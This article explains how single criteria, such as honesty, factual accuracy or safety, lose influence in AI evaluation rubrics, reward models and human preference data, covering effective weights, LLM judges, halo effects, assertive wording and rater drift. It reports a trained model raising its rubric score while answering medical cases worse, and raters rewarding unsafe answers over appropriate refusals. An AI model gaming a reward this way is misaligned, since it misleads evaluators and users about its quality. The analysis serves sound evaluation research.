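# Silent neglect of one criterion in multi-criteria AI evaluation rubrics

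## What does it mean for a criterion to be neglected?

An AI evaluation rubric is a written list of criteria that people or programs use to grade the responses of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers use rubrics for tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice, writing essays or holding ordinary conversations. A rubric for medical advice might list factual accuracy, plain wording and a clear instruction to see a doctor when the symptoms call for it. Rubrics often give each criterion a weight. Developers use the grades to help compare models, and they can also turn the grades into a reward and train a model to increase it.

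A criterion is neglected when violating it changes the final score, or the behaviour of a model trained on that score, much less than the rubric's stated weights imply. The stated weights record what the rubric's designers intended, but the grades may follow different weights. The neglect is silent when people look only at total scores, because the criterion is still in the rubric, every response still gets a grade, and average scores can rise while responses get worse on the neglected criterion.

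### From a response to a score

The most familiar criteria for AI assistants are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell and colleagues, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts them among the most influential frameworks. In the 2021 definitions, a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests, an honest one tries to convey accurate information and avoid deceiving them, and a harmless one tries to avoid harming them. These terms are loose and they overlap. For example, an assistant that invents a drug dose fails on all three. They can also conflict, since the fullest answer to a question about poisons may be the most dangerous one.

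A rater is a person who applies criteria like these, either by scoring responses or by comparing them. An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to do the same. Either can use an analytic or a holistic rubric. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for such grading, defines analytic rubrics as those with a separate score for each criterion and holistic rubrics as those that end in one overall score. Schools have long used both kinds. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), summarizing the educational research in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, write that holistic judgments are faster but less informative.

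The overall verdict, the single score or choice a grader gives after considering everything, is important because much training data contains nothing else. A rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response one number. The choices are usually related to the numbers by the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. If the reward model gives response A the number r(A) and response B the number r(B), the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

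In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of a course on the subject, Lambert points out that a single preference number combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and the rater's own taste. OpenAI gave the raters for InstructGPT, one of its early instruction-following models, pages of guidance on ranking helpful, truthful and harmless responses. But a choice between two responses does not record which quality decided it, so someone who later reads the data cannot tell whether the rater weighed all three or forgot one.

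Graders who score the criteria separately leave a better trail, and then somebody has to put the pieces back together. The most common method is a weighted sum:

S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₖXₖ

Here Xᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works in training. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine or science, and labelled each item by importance. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3, and items about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. An LLM judge marked each item as satisfied or not, and the score was the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. If a rubric has two essential items, one important item and one optional item, the total weight is 3.0, and a response that fails only one essential item scores 2.0 / 3.0, or about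 0.67.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This version produced the strongest results overall, and they describe the fixed weighted sum as easier to control but sometimes brittle. But anyone can look up how much an essential item is supposed to count in a weighted sum, whereas a judge giving a single rating weighs the items internally, and those weights can only be inferred from how its ratings vary.

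Many systems give every criterion the same weight without considering how important each one is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes equal weighting as typical of existing rubric-based judges. Equal weighting implies that all the criteria are equally important, even though it looks neutral. That is a strong claim when the list includes both a safety requirement and a preference for short paragraphs.

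Developers can use the finished score to rank candidate responses, select good examples as training data, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026). Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 16 responses to each question and a judge score them all. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then made the better-scoring responses more likely. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so only relative scores affect training.

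### Detection, weighting and training signal

A criterion can be neglected at three points along this path. A grader may fail to notice a violation, or may notice it but give it very little weight. The violation may also count in the score but still give the training algorithm almost no signal.

Pan and colleagues illustrate a failure of detection with two responses to an anxious user who asks how to handle a job interview. One acknowledges the worry and gives warm, practical advice. The other gives correct steps in a curt, dismissive tone. The rubric has five equally weighted criteria, one of them empathetic tone, and the judge wrongly credits the curt response with empathy. The curt response scores 4/5 and the warm one 3/5, the reverse of what people prefer. The error came from the judge's misreading of the text, which carried through to the total, and not from the weight on empathy.

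A criterion is most obviously lost at weighting when a rater sees that an answer contains a false claim and picks it anyway because it is fuller and better written. The loss is less obvious in automatic grading. Some LLM judges return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and the gap between their scores for satisfying and violating a criterion can be much larger for some criteria than for others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured this gap with Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, on a dataset in which the correct verdict on every criterion is known. They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score on responses that truly satisfy it minus the average score on responses that do not. On the judge's raw confidence scale, the gain averaged about 22, with a variance of 86 (a standard deviation of about 9).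 So even though the criteria had equal weights, a response that goes from violating a criterion to satisfying it gains about 13 points in total score if the criterion's reward gain is one standard deviation below average, and about 31 if it is one standard deviation above.

A criterion can lose its influence on training even when the grader makes no errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes criteria whose scores bunch together in a narrow range. For example, if a criterion measures how closely a response matches a reference text, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. The grader has scored them correctly, but the difference is so small that it hardly affects which response in the group scores highest overall. If every response in a group gets the same score on a criterion, that criterion cancels out of every comparison,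 whatever its weight, and the group provides no training signal for it.

A fix for one of these problems may not work for another. Doubling the weight on honesty won't help with lies the judge can't detect. If all the sampled responses are alike on a criterion, using a more accurate judge won't help either.

Detection and weighting are hard to separate in practice because both change how much a criterion affects the final score. Fan and colleagues show that a criterion with stated weight w and reward gain Δ affects the expected score as if its weight were w × Δ. If the judge answers only yes or no, the gain is the rate at which it passes good responses minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. A judge that passes every honest response and 70 percent of dishonest ones has a gain of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 on honesty, so on average honesty counts for 30 percent of its stated weight. A judge that catches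 every lie but deducts only 0.3 of a point for it would have the same average effect on final scores. The two judges need different repairs, and they can be told apart only by looking at the separate scores on honesty.

With yes-or-no scores, Fan and colleagues found an average gain of 0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. Since the gain cannot exceed 1, a spread that wide means that some criteria kept very little of their stated weight. When they used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on the raw scores. This is partly because criteria with a small gain often have noisy scores, and rescaling amplifies the noise too. Unequal effective weights therefore should not always be corrected by rescaling. Sometimes a criterion has little effective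 weight because the judge can tell little about it, and making it count more mostly makes the judge's errors count more.

### Stated weight, marginal weight and variance share

People use the word "weight" for several things, and much confusion about neglected criteria comes from sliding between them.

The stated weight is the importance that the rubric or its designers assign to a criterion. This weight can misstate how important the criterion is. Aich and colleagues treat weights as testable claims about importance, and they compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's opinions on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, less essential requirements tended to carry more credit. The panel consisted of five expert personas played by a language model, so the finding shows that human experts and simulated experts disagreed, but not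 who was right. Even if the panel was right, the fault lies with the rubric, and a grader who applies it faithfully neglects nothing in the sense used here.

The marginal weight of a criterion is how much the overall verdict changes when that criterion changes by one step and the others stay fixed. If a grader detects every violation and a program adds up the points, the marginal weight equals the stated weight. Otherwise researchers have to measure it, for example by adding one false claim to a response, changing nothing else, and seeing how far the score falls. Marginal weight comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether a criterion counts.

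The variance share is the fraction of the spread in overall scores that comes from one criterion. For a weighted sum S, the share of criterion i is

wᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

Var(S) is the variance of the total, which measures how widely the totals spread around their average. Cov(Xᵢ, S) is the covariance of the criterion with the total, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The shares always add to 1 because their numerators add up to the covariance of w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₖXₖ with S. That weighted sum is S itself, and the covariance of S with itself is Var(S), which is also the denominator.

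The shares can differ greatly from the stated weights. Suppose that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each have a stated weight of 1, and that their scores have standard deviations of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. If the scores are uncorrelated, each criterion contributes only its own variance, which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.01 out of a total of 1.26. If helpfulness and honesty instead have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if graders tend to find helpful answers trustworthy, their covariance is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total includes this covariance twice, so Var(S) rises to 1.76, and the numerator for each of the two criteria rises by 0.25.

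| Criterion | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Variance share, uncorrelated | Variance share, correlation of 0.5 between helpfulness and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1.0 | 79% | 71% |
| Honesty | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 28% |
| Harmlessness | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The three criteria therefore have very unequal shares despite their equal weights, and harmlessness explains less than one percent of the differences between scores. The correlation shifted part of helpfulness's share to honesty, even though the weights did not change and honesty did not become more variable.

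Researchers in educational measurement encountered this problem decades ago, when they combined the parts of an examination into one mark. They call the multiplier that a test designer chooses for a part its nominal weight, and the part's actual contribution to the spread of marks its effective weight. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) credit the idea of effective weights, and the formula above, to Stanley and Wang (1968) and Wang and Stanley (1970). The study, published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2013, examined six composite indicators, which merge several statistics into one ranking of countries or universities. It found that the stated weights of these indicators, which included the Human Development Index, hardly ever matched the measured importance of the parts.

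In one of their examples, a university dean grades the faculty on publications, teaching, and office hours with administrative work. The dean gives all three equal weight and scales them to equal variance. But people who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7. As a result, the squared correlation with the final grade is 0.66 for teaching and only 0.23 for publications. By the variance-share formula, the figures are 39 and 23 percent, so the gap is narrower but teaching still has more influence. A rubric with several overlapping items on style and a single item on truthfulness has much the same structure.

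Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure based on correlation because the variance share can be negative. For example, suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1 and harmlessness 0.5, with equal weights and a correlation of −0.6, which could happen if the most forthcoming answers are also the riskiest. The shares are then about 108 percent for helpfulness and −8 percent for harmlessness. A negative share makes little sense as part of a whole, but it is a useful warning that the safer responses in this set tend to get lower totals, even though the rubric rewards safety.

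A large variance share can also mislead, because some of it may be measurement error. In *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2016) analyzes an invented but realistic test with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions. The multiple-choice part is meant to make up 60 percent of the score range. For the lasting differences between test-takers, the effective weights are close to that plan, at 58 percent for multiple choice and 42 percent for free response. For measurement error, they are 32 and 68 percent, so the four free-response questions contribute more than twice as much error as the 100 multiple-choice questions. Similarly, a judge who scores tone erratically will give tone a large variance share, but much of it will come from the judge's own inconsistency.

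### Why a small share does not prove neglect

Harmlessness has a share below one percent in the table above, but the grader may still be applying it correctly. Its standard deviation of 0.1 is what a pass-or-fail check has when 99 percent of responses pass. Perhaps nearly all the responses were safe and the grader took a full point off the rare unsafe one, as the designers intended.

Two hypothetical graders use a rubric that demands a full-point deduction for an unsafe response. The first sees a set of responses in which 1 in 100 is unsafe, and deducts the full point. The second sees a set in which 1 in 10 is unsafe, but deducts only a third of a point. A pass-or-fail criterion contributes a variance of d² × p × (1 − p), where d is the deduction and p is the fraction of responses that fail. This is 1 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, for the first grader, and 1/9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.01, for the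 second. If everything else is equal, safety has practically the same variance share for both graders, even though the first applies the rubric as written and the second discards two thirds of the penalty.

Pairs of responses that differ in safety but are otherwise as alike as possible can show whether a grader is neglecting a safety criterion or the criterion just rarely comes into play. If the safe response reliably wins by about the margin that the criterion's stated weight implies, the grader is applying the criterion. If the margin is a small fraction of that, the grader is neglecting it, regardless of any figure for the average response.

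Fan and colleagues studied pairs in which one response satisfies more criteria than the other and so should win. Criteria that both responses satisfy drop out of the comparison, leaving those that only one satisfies. The judge's original scores ranked 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when the difference in gains favoured the better response, but only 86.4 percent when it favoured the worse one. Pooling all the pairs would have hidden most of this gap.

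This is also why the usual quality check, the rate at which a judge agrees with trusted raters, is a poor measure of how a judge handles any single criterion. Suppose 1 percent of responses are unsafe. Two responses drawn at random then differ in safety only about 2 percent of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). A judge that ignores safety but is perfect on everything else will still agree with an ideal judge on at least 98 percent of the pairs.

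### Compensation

Even when detection and weighting are flawless, strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another in a weighted sum. The literature on multi-criteria decisions calls such a rule compensatory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contrasts it with non-compensatory rules, under which a poor result on any critical dimension limits the overall outcome, however good the rest is.

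In a linear sum, as Paruolo and colleagues note, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one quality offsets a loss of the other. Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential item a weight of 1.0, which equals the combined weight of one important item and one optional item. A response that fails an essential item can therefore recover the whole loss by satisfying just two lesser items that it would otherwise have missed, even though the word "essential" suggests that nothing can replace the item.

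Failing a single criterion lowers the score less as the rubric grows. In a list of 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth about 3 percent of the score. In each of 60 human-written rubrics, Aich and colleagues took the criteria that a panel judged essential and picked the one whose failure lowers the score least. A response that failed only that criterion kept 95 percent of the score on average.

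*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how a weighted-sum reward changed when a model's answers to 300 medical cases were edited in specific ways. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, a rough measure of the noise. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than the noise, while naming a concrete item, such as a condition or test, without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. An answer that omits the decisive advice but adds a medical term therefore scores higher. The experiment measured only the final reward, so it does not show how much of the missing penalty comes from low weights and how much from a judge that overlooked the deletion. The incentive is the same either way, and a model trained on this reward raised its rubric score while doing far worse on physician-written criteria that the researchers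 had held back from training.

Compensation between criteria can be reasonable. A slightly long answer that is unusually clear deserves a good grade, and a rule that failed a response for any single flaw would treat a clumsy sentence like a dangerous one. Compensation becomes a problem when designers put a requirement they regard as indispensable into a sum and rely on its weight to enforce it. A response can then miss the requirement and still score well if it can earn enough points on the other criteria. Designers can instead use a gate, a minimum requirement that a response must meet before its other merits count.

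People who give an overall verdict can make the same trade without a formula. A rater who picks the better of two responses may let charm make up for a false statement, and probably could not say how much charm that takes.

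## Which criteria do human raters underweight?

Researchers can estimate how raters trade one quality against another by comparing many overall verdicts with separate records of each response's faults. Factual accuracy is the clearest case of underweighting. It has a modest effect on overall ratings, and raters also miss many factual errors. Whether raters underweight safety depends on the group, since some groups reward it and others vote against it.

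### Factual errors in overall ratings

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall ratings with error reports for 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, irrelevance, false claims, misstating something in the request, and self-contradiction. A second group didn't see this list and rated the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

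Hosking and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the overall score from the errors:

predicted score = b₀ − b₁E₁ − b₂E₂ − … − b₁₀E₁₀

Eᵢ is 1 if the text contains error i and 0 otherwise, so bᵢ is the number of points the error takes off the score when the other errors stay the same. This estimates the criterion's marginal weight. Refusal had the largest weight. False claims and misstatements of the request also lowered the score, but by much less.

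A straight-line formula is a simplification, but some evidence suggests it fits human raters. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examined how reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, combine scores for a paper's soundness, contribution and presentation into an overall score. With soundness and contribution fixed, the overall score rose almost linearly with the presentation score.

Four of the ten error types, including harmful content, had a weight of zero, but this is weak evidence of what raters care about. The weights come from lasso regression, which shrinks all weights and sets small ones to exactly zero. In its usual form, if the errors are uncorrelated, it shrinks each weight by α / (p(1 − p)) points, where p is the fraction of texts with the error and α sets the strength of the shrinkage. With the α of 0.01 used here, the weight of an error that occurs in 1 percent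 of texts shrinks by about 1 point (0.01 / 0.0099), on a scale only 4 points wide. Harmful content was even rarer, so raters could have deducted a full point for it and its weight would still be zero. However, shrinkage does not explain the low weight of false claims. Crowdworkers reported false claims in about 6 percent of the texts and refusals in about 2 percent, so the method shrank the weight of refusals more, by about 0.5 points compared with 0.2 for false claims.

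It is less clear whether the raters did anything wrong. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a product description with one wrong detail may still be usable. The raters also had no rubric, so they had no stated weights to follow. The problem arises when a developer treats their scores as a summary of all ten criteria. The formula also doesn't show whether raters noticed the false claims and forgave them or simply missed them.

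### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested detection separately, on 1,500 further responses. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or technical, and a fifth set of responses had no style instruction. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, this time in seven categories, and the form told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. With refusals left out, the two groups reported false claims at very different rates:

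| Style | Responses with false claims, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of that rate in authoritative ones. They only had to say whether an error was present, so the difference doesn't reflect how much they think errors matter.

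The researchers' sample had only 300 responses, about 60 for each of five styles, so their rates for cautious and authoritative responses differ by just seven or so errors. They also designed the experiment, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent for authoritative responses is too wide for a few doubtful cases to explain.

Responses that sounded more assertive also had higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation does not prove that confidence raised the ratings. Still, telling the models to sound authoritative raised ratings slightly, and telling them to sound cautious produced the worst-rated responses, perhaps partly because 24 percent of those were refusals. Raters are less likely to catch an error in an authoritative answer, and they may also rate the answer higher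 for its style.

### Halo

Asking for a separate score on each criterion may not avoid these problems, because a rater's general impression can influence all the scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence, physique and leadership, were more closely correlated than seemed plausible.

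Scores for two criteria can correlate strongly even when raters judge both correctly. In a 1981 review, William Cooper distinguished true halo, where the qualities really do go together, from illusory halo, which the raters add. For example, a capable model may write answers that are both clearer and more accurate, so even a perfect rater's scores for clarity and accuracy will correlate. To show illusory halo, a researcher has to change one quality, leave another alone, and see whether the scores for the unchanged quality move.

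In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different request, as an attention check. Such a response is irrelevant, but there is no reason to expect it to contain more false claims than usual. Raters correctly marked it down for relevance and did not penalize it for repetition. But they also reported more false claims and more self-contradictions, even though they had been instructed, with almost this exact case as an example, that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality.

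The halo effect can make a neglected criterion look influential. As in the earlier example, honesty's share of the variance rises when its scores correlate with helpfulness scores. If the halo effect causes that correlation, raters are partly scoring helpfulness twice, so the larger share doesn't show that they check for lies.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluators who merged many criteria into a few general judgments. Over three rounds, three evaluators assessed four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts, and two analysts then studied their scores and comments. In the first two rounds, evaluators often justified a score on one criterion with remarks about another, such as discussing depth when asked about correctness. They seemed to rely on how complete, clear and natural an answer felt. Long answers with many references did well even when the references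 were poor. Agreement was also weak. For example, one evaluator gave a travel plan the lowest mark for relevance, another gave it the middle mark, and the third gave it the highest.

The study describes the problem in useful detail, but it cannot show how common the problem is. All the participants were researchers at one Portuguese university, and the analysts interpreted the comments by hand. The form asked about criteria with similar meanings, such as entailment, consistency and agreement, which may have caused some of the confusion. Oliveira and colleagues report that judgments drifted between rounds, but the tasks and forms also changed between rounds.

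### Safety and style in large preference datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets of human choices for qualities that distinguished the two responses in a pair, rather than choosing criteria in advance. They then tested which of these qualities predicted the choice.

First, they turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference with about 4 out of 32 possible features. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words, such as "refuses user's request". Another model checked the description against 300 other pairs. Finally, they estimated each feature's effect on the choice:

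P(A wins) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is how much more of feature j response A has than response B, ℓ is the difference in their lengths, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The constant α is a baseline, and βⱼ and γ are the weights of feature j and length. They used this formula to calculate how much a feature changes a response's chance of winning when length stays the same.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
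|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |

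LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The largest effect in their votes is a preference against refusals. Many refusals are unnecessary, so the researchers read the pairs where this feature was strongest to check whether the refusals were justified. The refusals were appropriate, the other response was often unsafe, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. Raters for HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, tended to do the opposite and marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests.

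Not all human raters, therefore, underweight safety. LMArena visitors write their own requests, and someone who asks for something unsafe is likely to be pleased to get it. With the HH-RLHF raters, the concern is honesty. They disliked expressions of uncertainty, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on their choices may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even where it is warranted.

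The researchers trained a small reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It scored 8.9 percent, while random guessing scores 25 percent. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and a reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2 percent with no clear loss on other skills. Reversing votes also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on its Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of the time.

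These effects are correlations, and a feature's name can suggest the wrong explanation for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or left. The example conversations suggest that these responses lost because sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked, not because raters opposed it.

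The study also cannot show how much raters care about truth. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Researchers also cannot learn from a dataset how much raters value a quality if the two responses never differ on it. On average, the features recovered about two thirds of the predictive signal that a full reward model found, so other factors may also have influenced the raters' choices.

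### Differences between raters, and what raters know about themselves

Opposite preferences can cancel out in an average weight. The Community Alignment dataset identifies raters by number, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each rater's weights separately. Most raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. If the raters had split evenly, the average weight would have been near zero even though nearly everyone cared about the format.

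Experienced examiners also differ in which criteria they consider important. In a 2008 study, Thomas Eckes asked 64 raters of a test of German as a foreign language how important they considered nine scoring criteria, and sorted the raters into six types by their answers. A team mostly of one type could neglect a criterion that another team would enforce. But Eckes's types describe what raters say is important, which may not match how they grade.

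Psychologists have long used regression to infer people's weights from their judgments, and *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviews this research. In one experiment, *Ingredients of intuitive regression*, participants learned to predict one quantity from another. The weights inferred from their predictions were more accurate than the weights they stated. They also applied their own method inconsistently, which made their predictions worse.

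Expert reviewers are also inconsistent. *Learning What Evaluators Value* measured how much overall scores still varied after accounting for the criterion scores, and this remaining variation was about four times as large for human reviewers as for a GPT model. Raters' explanations of their choices are still somewhat informative. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 choices with the reasons raters wrote down. In 60.4 percent of cases, the reason matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two responses, compared with 33.3 percent for features picked at random from the rest.

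A long rubric may itself dilute each criterion in a rater's mind. Birnbaum (1976) found that when people made predictions from several cues, each cue had less effect the more cues there were. This fits a model in which people average the cues instead of adding them up:

judgment = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here sᵢ is the value a person infers from cue i and wᵢ is its weight. If raters treat criteria like equally weighted cues, adding eight style items to a rubric with only honesty and helpfulness would cut honesty's influence from a half to a tenth, even if no program adds up the points. But Birnbaum's participants were making predictions, and people who grade with a rubric may behave differently.

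### When helpfulness comes first by design

Sometimes raters give a criterion little weight because the developer asks them to. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

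Even the final instructions allowed exceptions. They told labellers to prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. For example, a labeller could follow the rules and still prefer an excellent cake recipe that contained a small mistake. A single fixed weight for truthfulness cannot describe this policy, because the weight depends on the size of the mistake and the subject.

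Ouyang and colleagues published these priorities, so this was not silent neglect. But someone who analyzed the training data using the final instructions could mistake the same labels for neglect. Ouyang and colleagues also revised the instructions during the project, so an auditor would need the version the labellers had when they made each choice.

### Preference or oversight?

Raters may give a criterion little weight because it matters little to them. Someone can know that an answer contains a small mistake and still prefer it, and many LMArena visitors who vote against refusals probably do prefer an answer. Asking these raters to take more care would not change their verdicts. A developer who wants a different outcome has to overrule them, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed votes. If raters instead missed the problem, better tools or more time could help.

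In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a real preference should stay the same when the same person is asked again or the question is reworded, and they found many ratings that did not. One person in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, where people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of the comparisons between differently worded versions of the same request. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

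The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the pattern is a reason to doubt that every lenient rating reflects considered tolerance of harm.

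A rater can be consistent without applying the intended criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a repeat test while grading something other than what the designers intended. Interviews, or pairs of responses that differ only in the intended quality, could reveal this.

Another possible test is to remind raters of a criterion. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed the reported errors more closely when raters had first checked for those errors. This suggests that raters underweight a criterion partly because they don't think about it. But those raters supplied both the error reports and the scores, so a general impression could have influenced both.

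A cleaner experiment would let raters choose between two responses, then point out a false claim in the response they chose and let them choose again. Raters who kept their choice would be showing a preference, while those who switched would probably have missed the claim or not considered it. Some might switch just because an experimenter had criticized their choice, so a control group should hear about a trivial flaw instead.

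## Do fatigue and time change what human raters attend to?

The estimates of raters' weights so far assume that the weights stay the same, but people often grade AI responses for hours at a time over many weeks. A tired rater might stop checking facts but keep judging tone and format, which are easy to see. Studies of annotation and exam scoring find rater drift, a change over time in how the same rater applies the same rubric. Very few can show whether one criterion lost weight while the others kept theirs.

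### What would count as evidence

Suppose a rater's overall verdict on a response at time t is

V(t) = a(t) + b₁(t)X₁ + b₂(t)X₂ + … + bₖ(t)Xₖ + e(t)

Here Xᵢ is the response's true quality on criterion i, bᵢ(t) is the marginal weight of that criterion at time t, a(t) is the rater's general leniency, and e(t) is random error. If the error grows, or all the weights shrink together, the rater is rating less well overall. If only a(t) changes, the rater has become harsher or more lenient. A rater has begun to neglect a criterion only if its weight falls relative to the others.

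Changes in leniency matter a lot in exams, where a student's mark shouldn't depend on when the examiner read the paper. They matter less for preference data, because a rater who compares two responses applies the same leniency to both and it cancels out. Pass-or-fail criteria are an exception, because a rater who grows lenient about harm will start to pass borderline violations. If this rater passes every harmless response, and the share of harmful ones that pass rises from 10 to 40 percent, the gap between the two pass rates falls from 90 to 60 percentage points, and harmlessness loses a third of its effective weight.

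Some models of annotators have no room for the loss of a single criterion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator treats each comparison carefully with some probability η and otherwise flips a coin:

P(annotator prefers A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

Here p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers A. If η is 0.8, a preference of 90 percent becomes 82 percent and a preference of 60 percent becomes 58 percent, so every preference moves a fifth of the way towards 50 percent. By contrast, if an annotator stopped checking facts but still judged style carefully, their preferences would fall to 50 percent when responses differ only in accuracy and stay the same when they differ only in style.

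### Falling agreement in a long annotation project

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Over roughly ten weeks, they did a short training set and then seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured with Randolph's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

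The students' average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 in the training set to 1.7–1.9 by the last two batches. Two of the three annotators showed a consistent rise, and the third a weaker one. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot" labelling.

The run lengths are weaker evidence of autopilot than they look. If tweets arrive in random order, even a careful annotator's runs will average about 1 / (1 − Σpⱼ²) tweets, where pⱼ is the share of tweets with label j. About 15 percent of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. The observed runs were therefore a little shorter than expected by chance at the start and a little longer at the end. A batch with fewer positive tweets would also produce longer runs. If only 5 percent were positive and the rest split evenly between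 negative and neutral, a careful annotator's runs would average 1.8.

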